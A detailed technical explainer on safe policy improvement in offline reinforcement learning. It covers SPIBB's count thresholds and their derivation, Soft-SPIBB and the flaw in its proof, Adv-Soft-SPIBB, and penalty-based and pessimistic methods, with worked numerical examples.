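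The original algorithm also did slightly better than the variant in this experiment, which helps to explain why the variant had won before. When a decent default policy collects the data, the actions it rarely takes tend to be bad, so a low count is weak evidence that an action is worth dropping, and the variant benefits from this. When the data are collected at random, a low count is due to chance and isn't evidence against the action.

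Later work has qualified these results but not overturned them. Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on randomly generated problems and on their boat simulation. Methods that restrict the policy had the best 1%-CVaR when data were scarce, but the two original SPIBB algorithms were the weakest of that group. *More for Less* (2023) applied tighter statistical bounds to the same grid and default policy, and its best method began to improve on the default with about half as much data as SPIBB needed. Galesloot and colleagues questioned the assumption that the default is safe to copy. They added a filter, computed from the dataset and a list of dangerous states, that removes risky actions from both the default and the learned policy. Over 1,000 runs on each of four test problems, SPIBB generally did better with the filter than without it when data were scarce, and the gains were largest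 in the worst runs.

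## How many visits make a state-action pair known?

The safety theorem says how much slack ζ a given count threshold N∧ buys. Users usually want the reverse: they name a loss they can tolerate and ask how many visits each pair needs. The improvement that the estimated model predicts is unknown before training, so the calculation sets it to zero, its lowest possible value. Squaring both sides of the theorem's formula for ζ and solving for N∧ then gives

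N∧ = 32 · V_max² · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ² · (1 − γ)² )

### Where the factors come from

The logarithm starts from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003, which does for a whole distribution over next states what Hoeffding's inequality does for a coin. Take the absolute difference between the estimated and the true probability of each next state, and add these differences up. After N visits, the probability that the total reaches ε is at most 2^|S| · exp(−Nε²/2). Petrik and colleagues multiply this by |S|·|A|, because the estimate could fail at any of the pairs, set the result equal to δ and solve for ε:

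ε = √( (2/N) · ln( |S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

Laroche and colleagues' formula has an extra 2 inside the logarithm, presumably because they also estimate the rewards, which Petrik and colleagues assume are known.

In the proof of the theorem, an error of ε shifts the return of one policy by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because errors in the estimated rewards and errors in the transition probabilities can each shift the return by up to ε·V_max per step. Comparing two policies doubles the factor to 4. Squaring the 4 gives 16, and multiplying by the 2 under the square root gives 32.

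Laroche and colleagues suspect that their proof includes an unnecessary factor of 2, but they have not proved the result without it. Removing it would cut the threshold to a quarter of its current value. The older result that SPIBB extends already has 8 in place of 32, but it requires every pair in the dataset to reach the threshold.

### Two million visits on a small river

Wet Chicken is a test problem in which a person paddles a small boat on a river, represented as a five-by-five grid, that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but a boat that goes over starts again at the far end. The five actions are drift, hold, paddle back, go left and go right. Scholl and colleagues used a default policy that steers for the middle of the river and then paddles back to stay there, except that it acts at random 10% of the time. This policy has a performance of 29.8,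 compared with 43.1 for the best possible policy and 20.7 for acting entirely at random.

They set V_max at about 20, after shifting the scale so that performances centre on zero, with γ = 0.95 and a slack of 8. For δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.8 and the formula gives about 2.07 million visits per pair. (Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95. Their printed formula also omits the square on V_max, although their number includes it.)

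The default picks each of its less favoured actions only 2% of the time, so the boat would have to pass through a square about 103 million times before such an action became known there. With so many visits required, SPIBB would simply return the default policy, so Scholl and colleagues left it out of their test of safety guarantees. Even after that many visits, the guarantee has a slack of 8, which allows the new policy to fall to 21.8, barely better than paddling at random. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take 132 million visits per pair.

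The table shows how the threshold responds when one thing changes at a time.

| Change to the river problem | Visits needed per pair |
|---|---|
| None | 2.07 million |
| Slack halved, from 8 to 4 | 8.3 million |
| Horizon doubled, from 20 steps to 40, with V_max fixed | 8.3 million |
| Horizon doubled, and V_max doubled with it | 33 million |
| Failure probability cut from 0.05 to 0.005 | 2.25 million |
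| States doubled, from 25 to 50 | 3.5 million |

The rewards determine which of the two horizon rows applies. In the gridworld of the SPIBB experiments, no policy can earn more than 1 however far ahead the agent looks. On the river, the boat earns something at nearly every step, so a longer horizon also raises the largest possible return. Extra confidence adds relatively few required visits, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. The number of states is also inside the logarithm, but as an exponent, and that term accounts for two thirds of the logarithm in this example.

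### The thresholds people use

Scholl and colleagues used a threshold of 7 visits in their main experiments on the river and 10 on randomly generated problems. Laroche and colleagues report their main results at thresholds between 5 and 20. The proved requirement for the river is about 300,000 times that threshold of 7.

At 7 visits, the formula allows a loss of about 4,350 on a problem where returns lie between 0 and 80. No predicted improvement can be large enough to offset that loss, so the guarantee is uninformative. The problem arises before the horizon enters the calculation. At 7 visits ε is 2.7, but the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions can't exceed 2, so the bound allows any transition probabilities. It takes 13 visits for the bound to rule any out.

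Seven visits are few even for estimating a single probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. An outcome that happens one time in ten has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven visits, and a 12% chance in twenty.

So at these thresholds, as on the gridworld, the case for SPIBB rests on the copying mechanism and the experimental results, not on the theorem. The proof has to cover every environment of a given size, including one where all the errors favour the wrong actions and each does as much harm as an error can, and the test problems are evidently much easier than that.

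The way experimenters chose their thresholds also weakens the experimental evidence. Scholl and colleagues searched over settings and kept those that performed best, which they could do because they had the simulator. A hospital with one fixed dataset cannot try out several thresholds on its patients. The threshold hardly affected SPIBB's safety on the gridworld, but on random problems with 50 states and a near-optimal default policy, Laroche and colleagues found that even the looser variant of SPIBB became slightly unsafe when the threshold was too low. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still described the data needed for the guarantee as substantial and presented a user-chosen threshold as the practical alternative.

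### Splitting transitions into two-way branches

The term 2^|S| allows for any action to lead to any state, which is rarely possible. In the gridworld, a move can end in only a few neighbouring squares. If the user knew that each action on the river had only four possible outcomes, 2⁴ could replace 2²⁵ and the threshold would fall to about 900,000. *More for Less* (Wienhöft and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar reduction without this knowledge by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions.

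Suppose that drifting from some square takes the boat to square A with probability 0.5, to B with 0.3 and to C with 0.2. The rewritten model splits this move into two steps. In the first, the boat goes to A with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters an imaginary intermediate state. From there, it goes to B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives back the original numbers, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for B and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for C. The data can be rewritten in the same way. If ten recorded attempts ended five times in A, three times in B and twice in C, the first step has ten observations and the second has five, and the estimates are the same as before.

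The intermediate states offer no choice of action, give no reward and take no time, so every policy performs exactly as it did in the original model. The rewritten model is needed only for the proof, and the only change to SPIBB is a lower threshold.

The proof gains because every step now has at most two outcomes, which reduces 2^|S| to 4. In exchange, it has to cover the intermediate states as well, and there can be nearly |S|²·|A| states in all. The logarithm becomes

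ln( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ )

which grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For the river, this lowers the threshold from 2.07 million to 1.18 million. The saving is larger in larger problems. *More for Less* works through an example with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and both δ and ζ equal to 0.1, for which the two formulas give:

| States | Original threshold | With two-way branches |
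|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

The paper reports a tenfold saving at around a hundred states, but its formulas give a factor of 4.8. The result is worse only for problems with very few states and many actions.

A further refinement treats each two-way branch as the toss of a biased coin. The beta distribution can then be used to calculate directly how plausible each bias is after a given number of tosses, which is more precise than using a general-purpose inequality. No closed formula gives the resulting threshold, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. For 100 states, the threshold is about 16 million visits, which is infeasible in practice according to the paper.

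The experiments therefore started from a practical threshold for each of three problems. These were the gridworld, the river and Resource Gathering, a 376-state problem in which the agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. The original theorem gives a limit on the loss at the practical threshold, and the new bounds give the same limit at lower thresholds. The experiments ran SPIBB with all three thresholds on 1,000 datasets of each size. The lower thresholds let the policy improve sooner, which accounts for the halving of the data needed on the gridworld. On all three problems, the reduction in data roughly matched the reduction in the threshold.

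This shows that the lower thresholds work on these problems, but they could have been picked by hand in the original work. The permitted loss, which was the same in all three settings, was far too large to be a useful guarantee. The lasting gain is theoretical, because the number of states no longer dominates the required number of visits.

### Sharing data between pairs

Splitting transitions makes a pair known sooner by lowering the threshold. Pooling data from pairs that behave alike also helps, because it raises each pair's count. Petrik and colleagues modelled such a case in 2016, a battery that buys and sells electricity at changing prices. Their model has 1,000 state-action pairs, but the physics of charging is known and the price does not depend on what the battery does. The agent therefore only has to learn how the price moves between ten levels, and it can learn this from every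 recorded price change, whatever the battery's charge at the time.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) turns this into a general version of SPIBB. The user labels the transitions with parameters, whose values can be unknown, and pairs whose full sets of labels match share one count and one estimate. In the 2025 version of the gridworld, a move goes in the intended direction with an unknown probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3, and p is the same everywhere. The grid has 25 squares and four actions, so 100 pairs share a single parameter. At a threshold of 200, an average of two visits per pair is enough to make all of them known, whereas ordinary SPIBB would need 200 visits to each.

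The theorem still holds if the labels are right, because pooling two experiments with the same probability is the same as running one longer experiment. If one corner of the grid is more slippery than the rest, pooling will hide this, and the count there will be high even though there is hardly any relevant evidence.

The 2025 work also reduces the number of pairs that need data. It compares actions using only the rewards and the list of possible next states. If the best possible result of an action is worse than what the agent can guarantee from that state, no optimal policy uses that action, and the algorithm can delete it before seeing any data. SPIBB would otherwise keep copying the default's occasional use of it. A more exact version of this test was too slow to be practical. One solver took six hours on a single pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

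The experiments covered five problems, with 1,024 repetitions each and a threshold of 200:

| Problem | States | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | Pooling, with more than 100 times less data |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | Pooling, with more than 100 times less data |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | Pooling |
| Pac-Man | 498 | Deleting actions |
| Taxi | 501 | Both, with the largest gain from combining them |

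Where it applied, deleting actions gave savings of up to a factor of about 100. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent plays 20 rounds against a slightly biased opponent, who 40% of the time chooses the move that would have beaten the agent's previous one. Nine parameters describe this opponent completely, although the model has almost 4,000 state-action pairs.

Pooling also made the worst runs worse in Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, where their average performance fell further below the default policy's than it did without pooling. When pairs are pooled, a misleading sample distorts the estimate for every pair in the group instead of just one. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed this effect, and pooling still reduced the amount of data needed.

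*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* notes that all of these losses stayed within the slack the theorem permits. In rock-paper-scissors, the slack was 41.36 at the threshold of 200. The agent scores 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, so over 20 rounds the scores of two policies can differ by at most 40, and no result could have violated the bound. At the threshold of 1,000, the slack was 19.09, which excludes some outcomes but still allows an agent that used to break even to lose nearly every round.

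### What a count leaves out

**Variance.** The current on the river is stronger towards one bank and the turbulence is stronger towards the other. At the turbulent bank, chance can move the boat up to 3.5 squares in either direction in one step, while at the calm bank it is only 1.1. Twenty visits therefore say much more about drifting at the calm bank, but a count threshold treats the two the same. Scholl and colleagues discuss a bound by Maurer and Pontil (2009) that uses the variance v observed in the data. For n observations between 0 and 1, the margin of error is

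√( 2v · ln(4/δ) / n ) + 7 · ln(4/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.043 whatever the variance. The new margin is 0.020 if the variance is 0.01, and 0.057 if it is 0.25, the value for a fair coin. With 20 observations, the new margin's second term alone is 0.54, compared with 0.30 for Hoeffding's whole margin, so the new margin helps only when data are already plentiful. Scholl and colleagues tried it on methods related to SPIBB, and it made no significant difference in their main benchmark comparison.

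**The effect of an error.** An error of 0.1 in a transition probability changes an action's value by 0.1 if the two next states are worth 40 and 39, but by 4 if they are worth 40 and 0. The formula for N∧ treats every pair as if the values of its next states differed by the full range V_max. It also leaves out how often the agent visits the pair, though an error in a state that the policy almost never reaches does little harm to its average return. Petrik and colleagues prove a bound, for their own method, that weights the error in each state by how often the best policy and the default policy visit it. But the weights depend on the true environment, so a user cannot calculate them in advance and set a lower threshold where errors do little harm.

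The theorem assumes that the new policy will run in the environment that produced the data. SPIBB's visit count gives a record from ten years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If someone dredges the river, a pair with two million old visits still counts as known, and SPIBB will depart from the default there based on an outdated estimate. Adding more records from before the dredging would make that estimate seem more certain but no more accurate. Chandak and colleagues began to study safe policy improvement in changing environments in 2020.

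## Can the agent depart from its default policy by degrees?

SPIBB uses a count threshold, N∧, to decide where the agent can depart from its default policy. At N∧ = 10, the agent must keep the default's probability for any state-action pair with fewer than ten visits, but it can freely change the probability of a pair with ten or more. Yet the tenth visit narrows Hoeffding's margin of error by only about 5%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget for changes to the default policy. Its method, Soft-SPIBB, can change the default's probability for any action that appears in the data, but changes to poorly known actions use more of the budget.

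### A budget for each state

Each pair gets an uncertainty e(s, a), which shrinks as its visit count grows:

e(s, a) = √( (2/N(s, a)) · ln( 2·|S|·|A| / δ ) )

A second version, for errors in the transition probabilities instead of in the values of actions, has the familiar extra factor of 2^|S| inside the logarithm. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

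Here ε is a limit that the user chooses, not a margin of error. The agent multiplies the size of each change in probability by the uncertainty of the state-action pair, and the sum of these products cannot exceed ε. The sum includes both the actions that lose probability and those that gain it.

The constraint has this form because it limits the error in the agent's estimate of what it gains by changing the policy. Suppose each action's estimated value is wrong by at most e(s, a)·V_max. If the agent shifts probability between actions, its estimate of the resulting gain is then wrong by at most the sum above times V_max, which the constraint keeps to at most ε·V_max. A large change between two well-known actions can therefore be as safe, in this sense, as a small change involving one that is rare in the data.

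Strict SPIBB is the special case in which the uncertainty is infinite for unknown pairs and ε/2 for known ones. The agent then cannot change the probabilities of unknown pairs, but it can redistribute probability freely among known ones, because the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities add up to at most 2, and weighting them by ε/2 gives at most ε.

Some popular online methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also keep a new policy close to an old one, but the distance they allow does not depend on the amount of data supporting the change. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that such methods are poorly suited to fixed datasets. If the agent measures distance from the default, it is too cautious where data are plentiful. If it measures distance from its own latest policy, many small steps take it to the greedy learner's policy. The second objection is weaker for an online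 agent, which collects new data between steps. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that, in the online setting, keeping each update in a suitable neighbourhood of the current policy gives steady improvement.

### One state, two algorithms

The state below has the same default probabilities and estimated values as the one in the SPIBB example, but rounder visit counts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the uncertainty is 1/√N, without the constant, and the budget is 0.12.

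| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Visit count | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Soft-SPIBB, exact | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Soft-SPIBB, approximate | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Each unit of probability moved from A to C raises the estimated value by 2.0 and uses 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 of the budget, the best ratio of gain to budget used in this state. The budget of 0.12 allows a move of 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. This raises the estimated value from the default's 1.5 to 1.9, compared with 1.7 for SPIBB.

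This extra freedom can make the agent do worse than the default. If C's four visits were lucky and its true value is 0, the exact Soft-SPIBB policy is worth 0.7, less than the default's 0.9, while SPIBB's is worth 1.1. Errors in C's estimated value don't affect SPIBB's lead over the default, whereas Soft-SPIBB only limits the damage they do.

The exact algorithm solves the problem in each state as a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The absolute values are not linear, so the algorithm introduces an extra variable for each action that must be at least as large as the change in either direction. The approximate algorithm is simpler:

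1. Start from the default policy with the full budget E = ε.
2. Take the action with the lowest estimated value. It may give up at most E/2e of its probability, where e is its uncertainty.
3. Find the action that offers the largest gain in value divided by its own uncertainty. It may receive at most E/2e, now using its uncertainty.
4. Move as much probability as both limits allow and subtract the cost from E.
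5. Repeat with the next-lowest action until the budget or the list runs out.

In the example, the approximate algorithm first moves 0.06 of probability from D to B, which uses 0.066 of the budget. It then moves 0.27 from A to B, which uses the remaining 0.054. The estimated value is 1.695, slightly below SPIBB's, even though SPIBB's policy would have used only 0.08 of the budget. The approximate algorithm used more than half its budget on removing D because it works upwards from the worst action without considering how much of the budget changing that action uses.

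Either algorithm replaces SPIBB's improvement step, and the agent alternates it with re-estimating the values as before. The approximate version can cycle between policies, so it keeps the old probabilities in a state unless the new ones look at least as good. On a gridworld, it ran faster than SPIBB but took about twice as long as greedy learning.

### The original experiments

Nadjahi and colleagues ran their main comparison on randomly generated problems similar to gridworlds, with 50 states, four actions per state, and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In the hardest setting, the default achieved 90% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. They then added a second goal that was easier to reach, so that a less cautious method had something to find. They ran at least 100,000 repetitions, with 10 to 2,000 recorded journeys in each dataset.

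Greedy learning and RaMDP, which deducts a penalty for rarely tried actions, had the best averages in this setting, but their worst runs fell below the default. The approximate version of Soft-SPIBB beat both SPIBB algorithms on average and on the 1%-CVaR. The exact version was slightly better on average but slightly less safe, and the gain did not justify its extra computing time. Even over the worst 0.1% of runs, the approximate version fell only slightly below the default, and only when the default was near-optimal and there were fewer than 20 journeys.

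The navigation task used a simulated helicopter whose position and velocity vary continuously. Exact states never repeat, so a measure of how many recorded states lay nearby replaced the visit count. A neural network estimated the values of nine thrust actions. The default policy scored 2.30 on average and 1.59 over its worst 10% of runs. Each cell below gives the average over all runs, then over the worst 10%.

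| Recorded steps | Greedy network | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.91 / −1.00 | 2.74 / 1.91 | 2.72 / 1.88 |
| 3,000 | −0.72 / −1.00 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.23 / 2.38 |
| 6,000 | 0.07 / −1.00 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 / −1.00 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.61 / 2.69 |

A score of −1 means that the helicopter exceeded its speed limit. Falling back on the default matters far more here than doing so by degrees, and the soft version does better only on the larger datasets. The evidence about the worst runs is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The 300 runs for each dataset size came from 20 datasets, with 15 training runs on each, so the worst 30 could all come from two unlucky datasets. The experimenters also reported each method only at its best setting.

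### The safety proof and its assumption

Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe. One of their theorems requires the new policy to be "advantageous". This means that in every state its choices must be worth at least as much on average as the default's, if the agent follows the default afterwards. They could apply this theorem only to a version that stops after one round of improvement, because later rounds value each action by what the latest policy would earn. For the full algorithm, they relied on a theorem with a different condition, that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next. There must be a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every pair (s, a),

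average of e(s′, a′) over the next pair ≤ κ · e(s, a)

where the agent reaches the next pair by taking a in s and then following the default. At γ = 0.95, this lets the average uncertainty grow by at most about 5% per step.

The proof needs this condition because an error in an action's value includes errors in the values of whatever comes next, discounted by γ. If uncertainty grows by a factor of κ per step, the errors add up to e·(1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …), which is finite only when κγ is below 1. The sum is then e/(1 − κγ), and the permitted loss in the theorem includes the term

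(1 + γ) / ( (1 − γ)² · (1 − κγ) ) · ε·V_max

With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, this is 15,600 times ε·V_max. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledged that the bound is weaker than SPIBB's. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) repeated the bound as a looser guarantee without questioning the assumption.

### Two end states are enough to break it

Scholl and colleagues refuted the assumption in 2022 with a small counterexample. A starting state has one action, which leads with equal chance to one of n end states. If the dataset contains 100 starts and n is 2, each end state has about 50 visits. Leaving out the constant, the uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 at the start and 1/√50 = 0.141 afterwards, which is larger by a factor of √2. An uneven split increases the uncertainty further. With 80 visits to one end state and 20 to the other, the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.168.

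With n end states, the factor is at least √n, and the assumption fails once √n exceeds 1/γ. Two end states are therefore enough to make it fail for any γ above about 0.71, and a large enough n makes it fail for any positive γ. Collecting more data does not help, because the additional starts are also divided among the end states.

Uncertainty grows here because the data from one state-action pair are spread over several others that the agent can reach in no other way. The growth would be the same if the n states led back to the start instead of ending the episode, as Scholl (2021) points out in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, a master's thesis that preceded the joint paper. The example therefore also applies when the agent still has something to decide and learn after reaching those states.

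The assumption also failed on the random problems from the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no default policy and dataset that satisfied it at every pair. One cause is that an unvisited pair has infinite uncertainty, so any visited pair that can lead to it violates the assumption. Scholl removed this problem by capping the uncertainty at 2, the largest possible total difference between two probability distributions. At γ = 0.95, at least 30 of the roughly 200 pairs still violated the assumption, even with 10,000 journeys, five times the largest dataset in the original experiments.

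This leaves the full Soft-SPIBB algorithm without a proof, but it does not show that the algorithm is unsafe in practice, and the experimental results stand. The proof for the one-round version also has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of independent observations, but the algorithm calculates its values by planning in the estimated model, and Scholl and colleagues could find no way to apply the inequality to those values. The theorem for strict SPIBB does not use the assumption.

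### A version with a proof

The repaired algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds a second constraint. For each pair in the dataset, it averages the returns that the default actually earned after visiting that pair. Call this average Q̂(s, a). In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the default by these observed returns:

Σₐ Q̂(s, a) · [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ] ≥ 0

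The approximate algorithm enforces this with a running total that starts at zero. Suppose that in the example state the observed returns average 1.0 after A and 0.8 after C. Moving 0.2 of probability from A to C would bring the total to −0.04, so the algorithm blocks the move unless earlier moves have raised the total to at least 0.04. The model may still estimate the value of C at 3.0, because the new policy would do better after C than the default did. The repair can therefore block a shift towards actions that are better only if the agent also changes its later behaviour.

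Scholl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ε·G_max / (1 − γ)

and that the same holds from every starting state at once. G_max is the largest absolute return that a single run can produce. It replaces V_max because one lucky or unlucky run can lie outside the range of the averages.

The proof starts from the true difference in performance, which is a sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each visit contributes the advantage of the new policy's choices under the default's true action values. The budget limits the error from replacing these values with the observed averages to at most ε·G_max per visit, and the new constraint ensures that the sum computed with those averages is not negative. The discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

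The theorem requires the returns averaged for a pair to be independent. If a task consists of separate episodes, the agent can use at most one return per pair from each episode. In a continuous task, two returns that start close together share most of their rewards, so Scholl suggests using a return only if it starts long enough after the last one used for the discounted overlap to be negligible. At γ = 0.95, keeping the overlap below 5% means waiting 59 steps. Spacing the returns this way discards data and makes them only approximately independent, so Scholl recommends it only to users who need the guarantee.

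On the river with the waterfall, G_max is 40 after centring the returns on zero, so the permitted loss is 800ε. Setting ε to 0.01 limits the loss to 8, the slack for which SPIBB needed about two million visits per pair. With δ = 0.05, the agent can then swap one action entirely for another when both have about 680,000 visits. It can move a tenth of the probability with only 6,800 visits to each, too few for SPIBB to move any.

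The gains under these settings were small. The default policy scored 29.5, and the best possible policy scores 43.1. With a million recorded steps, Scholl and colleagues measured a 1%-CVaR of 32.1, or 35.4 for the version whose margin of error takes variance into account. With 10,000 steps, both versions reached only 29.7. No run fell below the guaranteed minimum of 21.5.

The settings that perform best in ordinary comparisons make the theorem useless. The best budget for the river was ε = 1, which permits a loss of 800 even though returns lie between 0 and 80. On the random problems, Nadjahi and colleagues used ε = 2, and their code appears to set δ = 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing.

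### Charging only for increases

Scholl and colleagues also propose Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which charges the agent for raising an action's probability but not for lowering it:

Σₐ e(s, a) · max{ 0, π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) } ≤ ε

This carries over the idea behind the looser SPIBB variant of Laroche and colleagues. In the example state, removing D now uses none of the budget, and only the probability added to B counts against it, at 0.1 per unit. A budget of 0.05 is enough to move all the probability from A and D to B, which gives B a probability of 0.8 and leaves C at 0.2, the same result as the looser variant.

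Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB has no safety proof. The safety argument for Adv-Soft-SPIBB needs a limit on both increases and decreases in an action's probability, because underestimating an action that the agent drops does as much harm as overestimating one that it adopts. The budget in Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB doesn't account for the risk of dropping a good action.

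## Is it safer to restrict the policy or to lower the value of uncertain actions?

SPIBB and its soft variants limit how far the learned policy can move from the default. An agent can instead use its visit counts to lower the estimated value of actions with little data, then choose the action with the highest adjusted estimate. Scholl and colleagues divide methods for safe policy improvement along this line. All of the methods alternate between estimating values and improving the policy, but restrictions change the improvement step and penalties change the value estimates. RaMDP and R-MIN, two of the penalty methods they tested, do not use the default policy. They can therefore learn from a dataset when the policy that collected it is unknown, but the agent has no default to fall back on where all its options are uncertain.

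### Three ways to mark an action down

RaMDP, the reward-adjusted method from the gridworld comparison, deducts a penalty from every estimated reward before the agent plans:

adjusted reward = R̂(s, a) − κ / √N(s, a)

With κ = 2, the penalty lowers the reward by 1 for an action with four visits and by 0.1 for an action with 400. Because the agent plans with the adjusted rewards, an action also loses value if it leads to poorly known state-action pairs. Petrik and colleagues derived the penalty from the margin of error in the transition probabilities. For the five-by-five gridworld, where no policy can earn more than 1, Laroche and colleagues calculate that this theory requires a κ of about 100, far above the 0.003 that worked.

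Scholl and colleagues made R-MIN by reversing R-max. R-MIN gives every unknown state-action pair the value R_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the lowest possible reward forever. It does this in every round of value estimation, so the low value spreads to actions that lead to unknown pairs. If all the actions in a state are unknown, they get the same value and R-MIN has no basis for choosing between them, whereas SPIBB would copy the default policy.

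DUIPI, which Schneegass and colleagues introduced in 2010, estimates the uncertainty of each action's value instead of relying on the count alone. It scores an action by

Q(s, a) − ξ · √Var Q(s, a)

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, then at ξ = 2.33 the true value is above the score with 99% probability. To get the variance, DUIPI repeatedly applies this formula, in which P̂(s′) and R̂(s′) are the estimated probability and reward of moving to s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′:

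Var Q(s, a) ≈ Σ over s′ of { [γP̂(s′)]² · Σ over a′ of π(a′ | s′)² · Var Q(s′, a′) + [R̂(s′) + γV(s′)]² · Var P̂(s′) + P̂(s′)² · Var R̂(s′) }

The three terms cover uncertainty about later values, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state with a single action, whose value has a standard deviation of 4. At γ = 0.95, this adds (0.95 × 0.5 × 4)² = 3.61 to the first action's variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.9. The penalty can therefore differ between two state-action pairs with the same visit count, depending on how noisy their outcomes are and what follows from them.

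### One state, opposite choices

The state from the Soft-SPIBB example shows how the two approaches can give different results. The last two rows give the action values after a RaMDP penalty with κ = 1 and κ = 4.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Visit count | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Value less 1/√N | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
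| Value less 4/√N | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

RaMDP always takes C at κ = 1 and always takes B at κ = 4, switching at κ = 3.75. R-MIN with a threshold of 10 also takes B. SPIBB still takes B with probability 0.7, C with 0.2 and D with 0.1. The next table shows what each policy earns in three cases: the estimates are right, C is worth 0 instead of 3.0, or D is worth 4 instead of 0.5.

| | Estimates right | C worth 0 | D worth 4 |
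|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.85 |
| SPIBB | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.05 |
| RaMDP, κ = 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| RaMDP, κ = 4, and R-MIN | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

SPIBB beats the default by 0.2 in every column. With the small penalty, the agent gambles on C. With the large penalty, it avoids that gamble and does better than SPIBB if C is bad, because it can drop C entirely. But it does worse than the default if D is good, because it gives up D, which was contributing to the default's performance.

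### Why a worst-case planner can ignore its goal

Robust planning is even more pessimistic, because it chooses the policy with the highest return in the worst plausible model. In the gridworld, its agents avoided the squares near the goal, which seemed risky because the data contained few visits to them. The agents stayed in the middle instead, where there was plenty of data showing that they would earn nothing.

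Suppose staying in the middle always earns 0, while the route to the goal has an estimated return of 0.6 but could return anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9 under the plausible models. A robust planner compares the worst cases, 0 and −0.1, and stays. Now suppose the default policy already takes the route, and the planner scores each option by its improvement over the default in the same model. The route scores 0 in every model. Staying scores +0.1 in the model where the route does worst but −0.9 in the model where it does best. Its worst-case improvement is therefore −0.9, so the agent should take the route.

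Requiring less confidence did not solve the problem. Laroche and colleagues tried ten confidence settings, which made little difference. With its safety test switched on, the method returned the default policy for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 journeys.

Galesloot and colleagues use worst-case planning only to filter actions. Their filter computes the lowest plausible probability that the agent can reach a target state without first entering a dangerous one, and removes actions for which this probability is too low. An agent that stays in the middle of the grid never reaches the target, so staying there does not count as safe. SPIBB then optimises over the remaining actions using the estimated model rather than the worst case.

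### What pessimism guarantees

The experiments with RaMDP and robust planning might suggest that marking actions down is a crude rule of thumb, but it has strong theoretical support. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a method called pessimistic value iteration for tasks with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Start from the last step and work backwards.
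2. Estimate each action's value from its reward and the value of the next state.
3. Subtract a margin Γ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in every such estimate.
4. Limit the result to the range of returns possible in the remaining steps.
5. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when estimating the step before.

If the margins hold, the learned policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most

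2 · Σ over steps h of the average of Γ(s_h, a_h) along the optimal policy's path

After the deduction, no action's score exceeds the value implied by its reward and the state values computed for the next step, so the agent will not choose an action merely because its few recorded outcomes were lucky. Each action on the optimal path may score too low, but by at most 2Γ, because the estimate can be off by up to Γ and the deduction subtracts another Γ. The bound depends only on the uncertainty of these actions, however little data there is on the bad ones, and the agent does not need to know which path is optimal.

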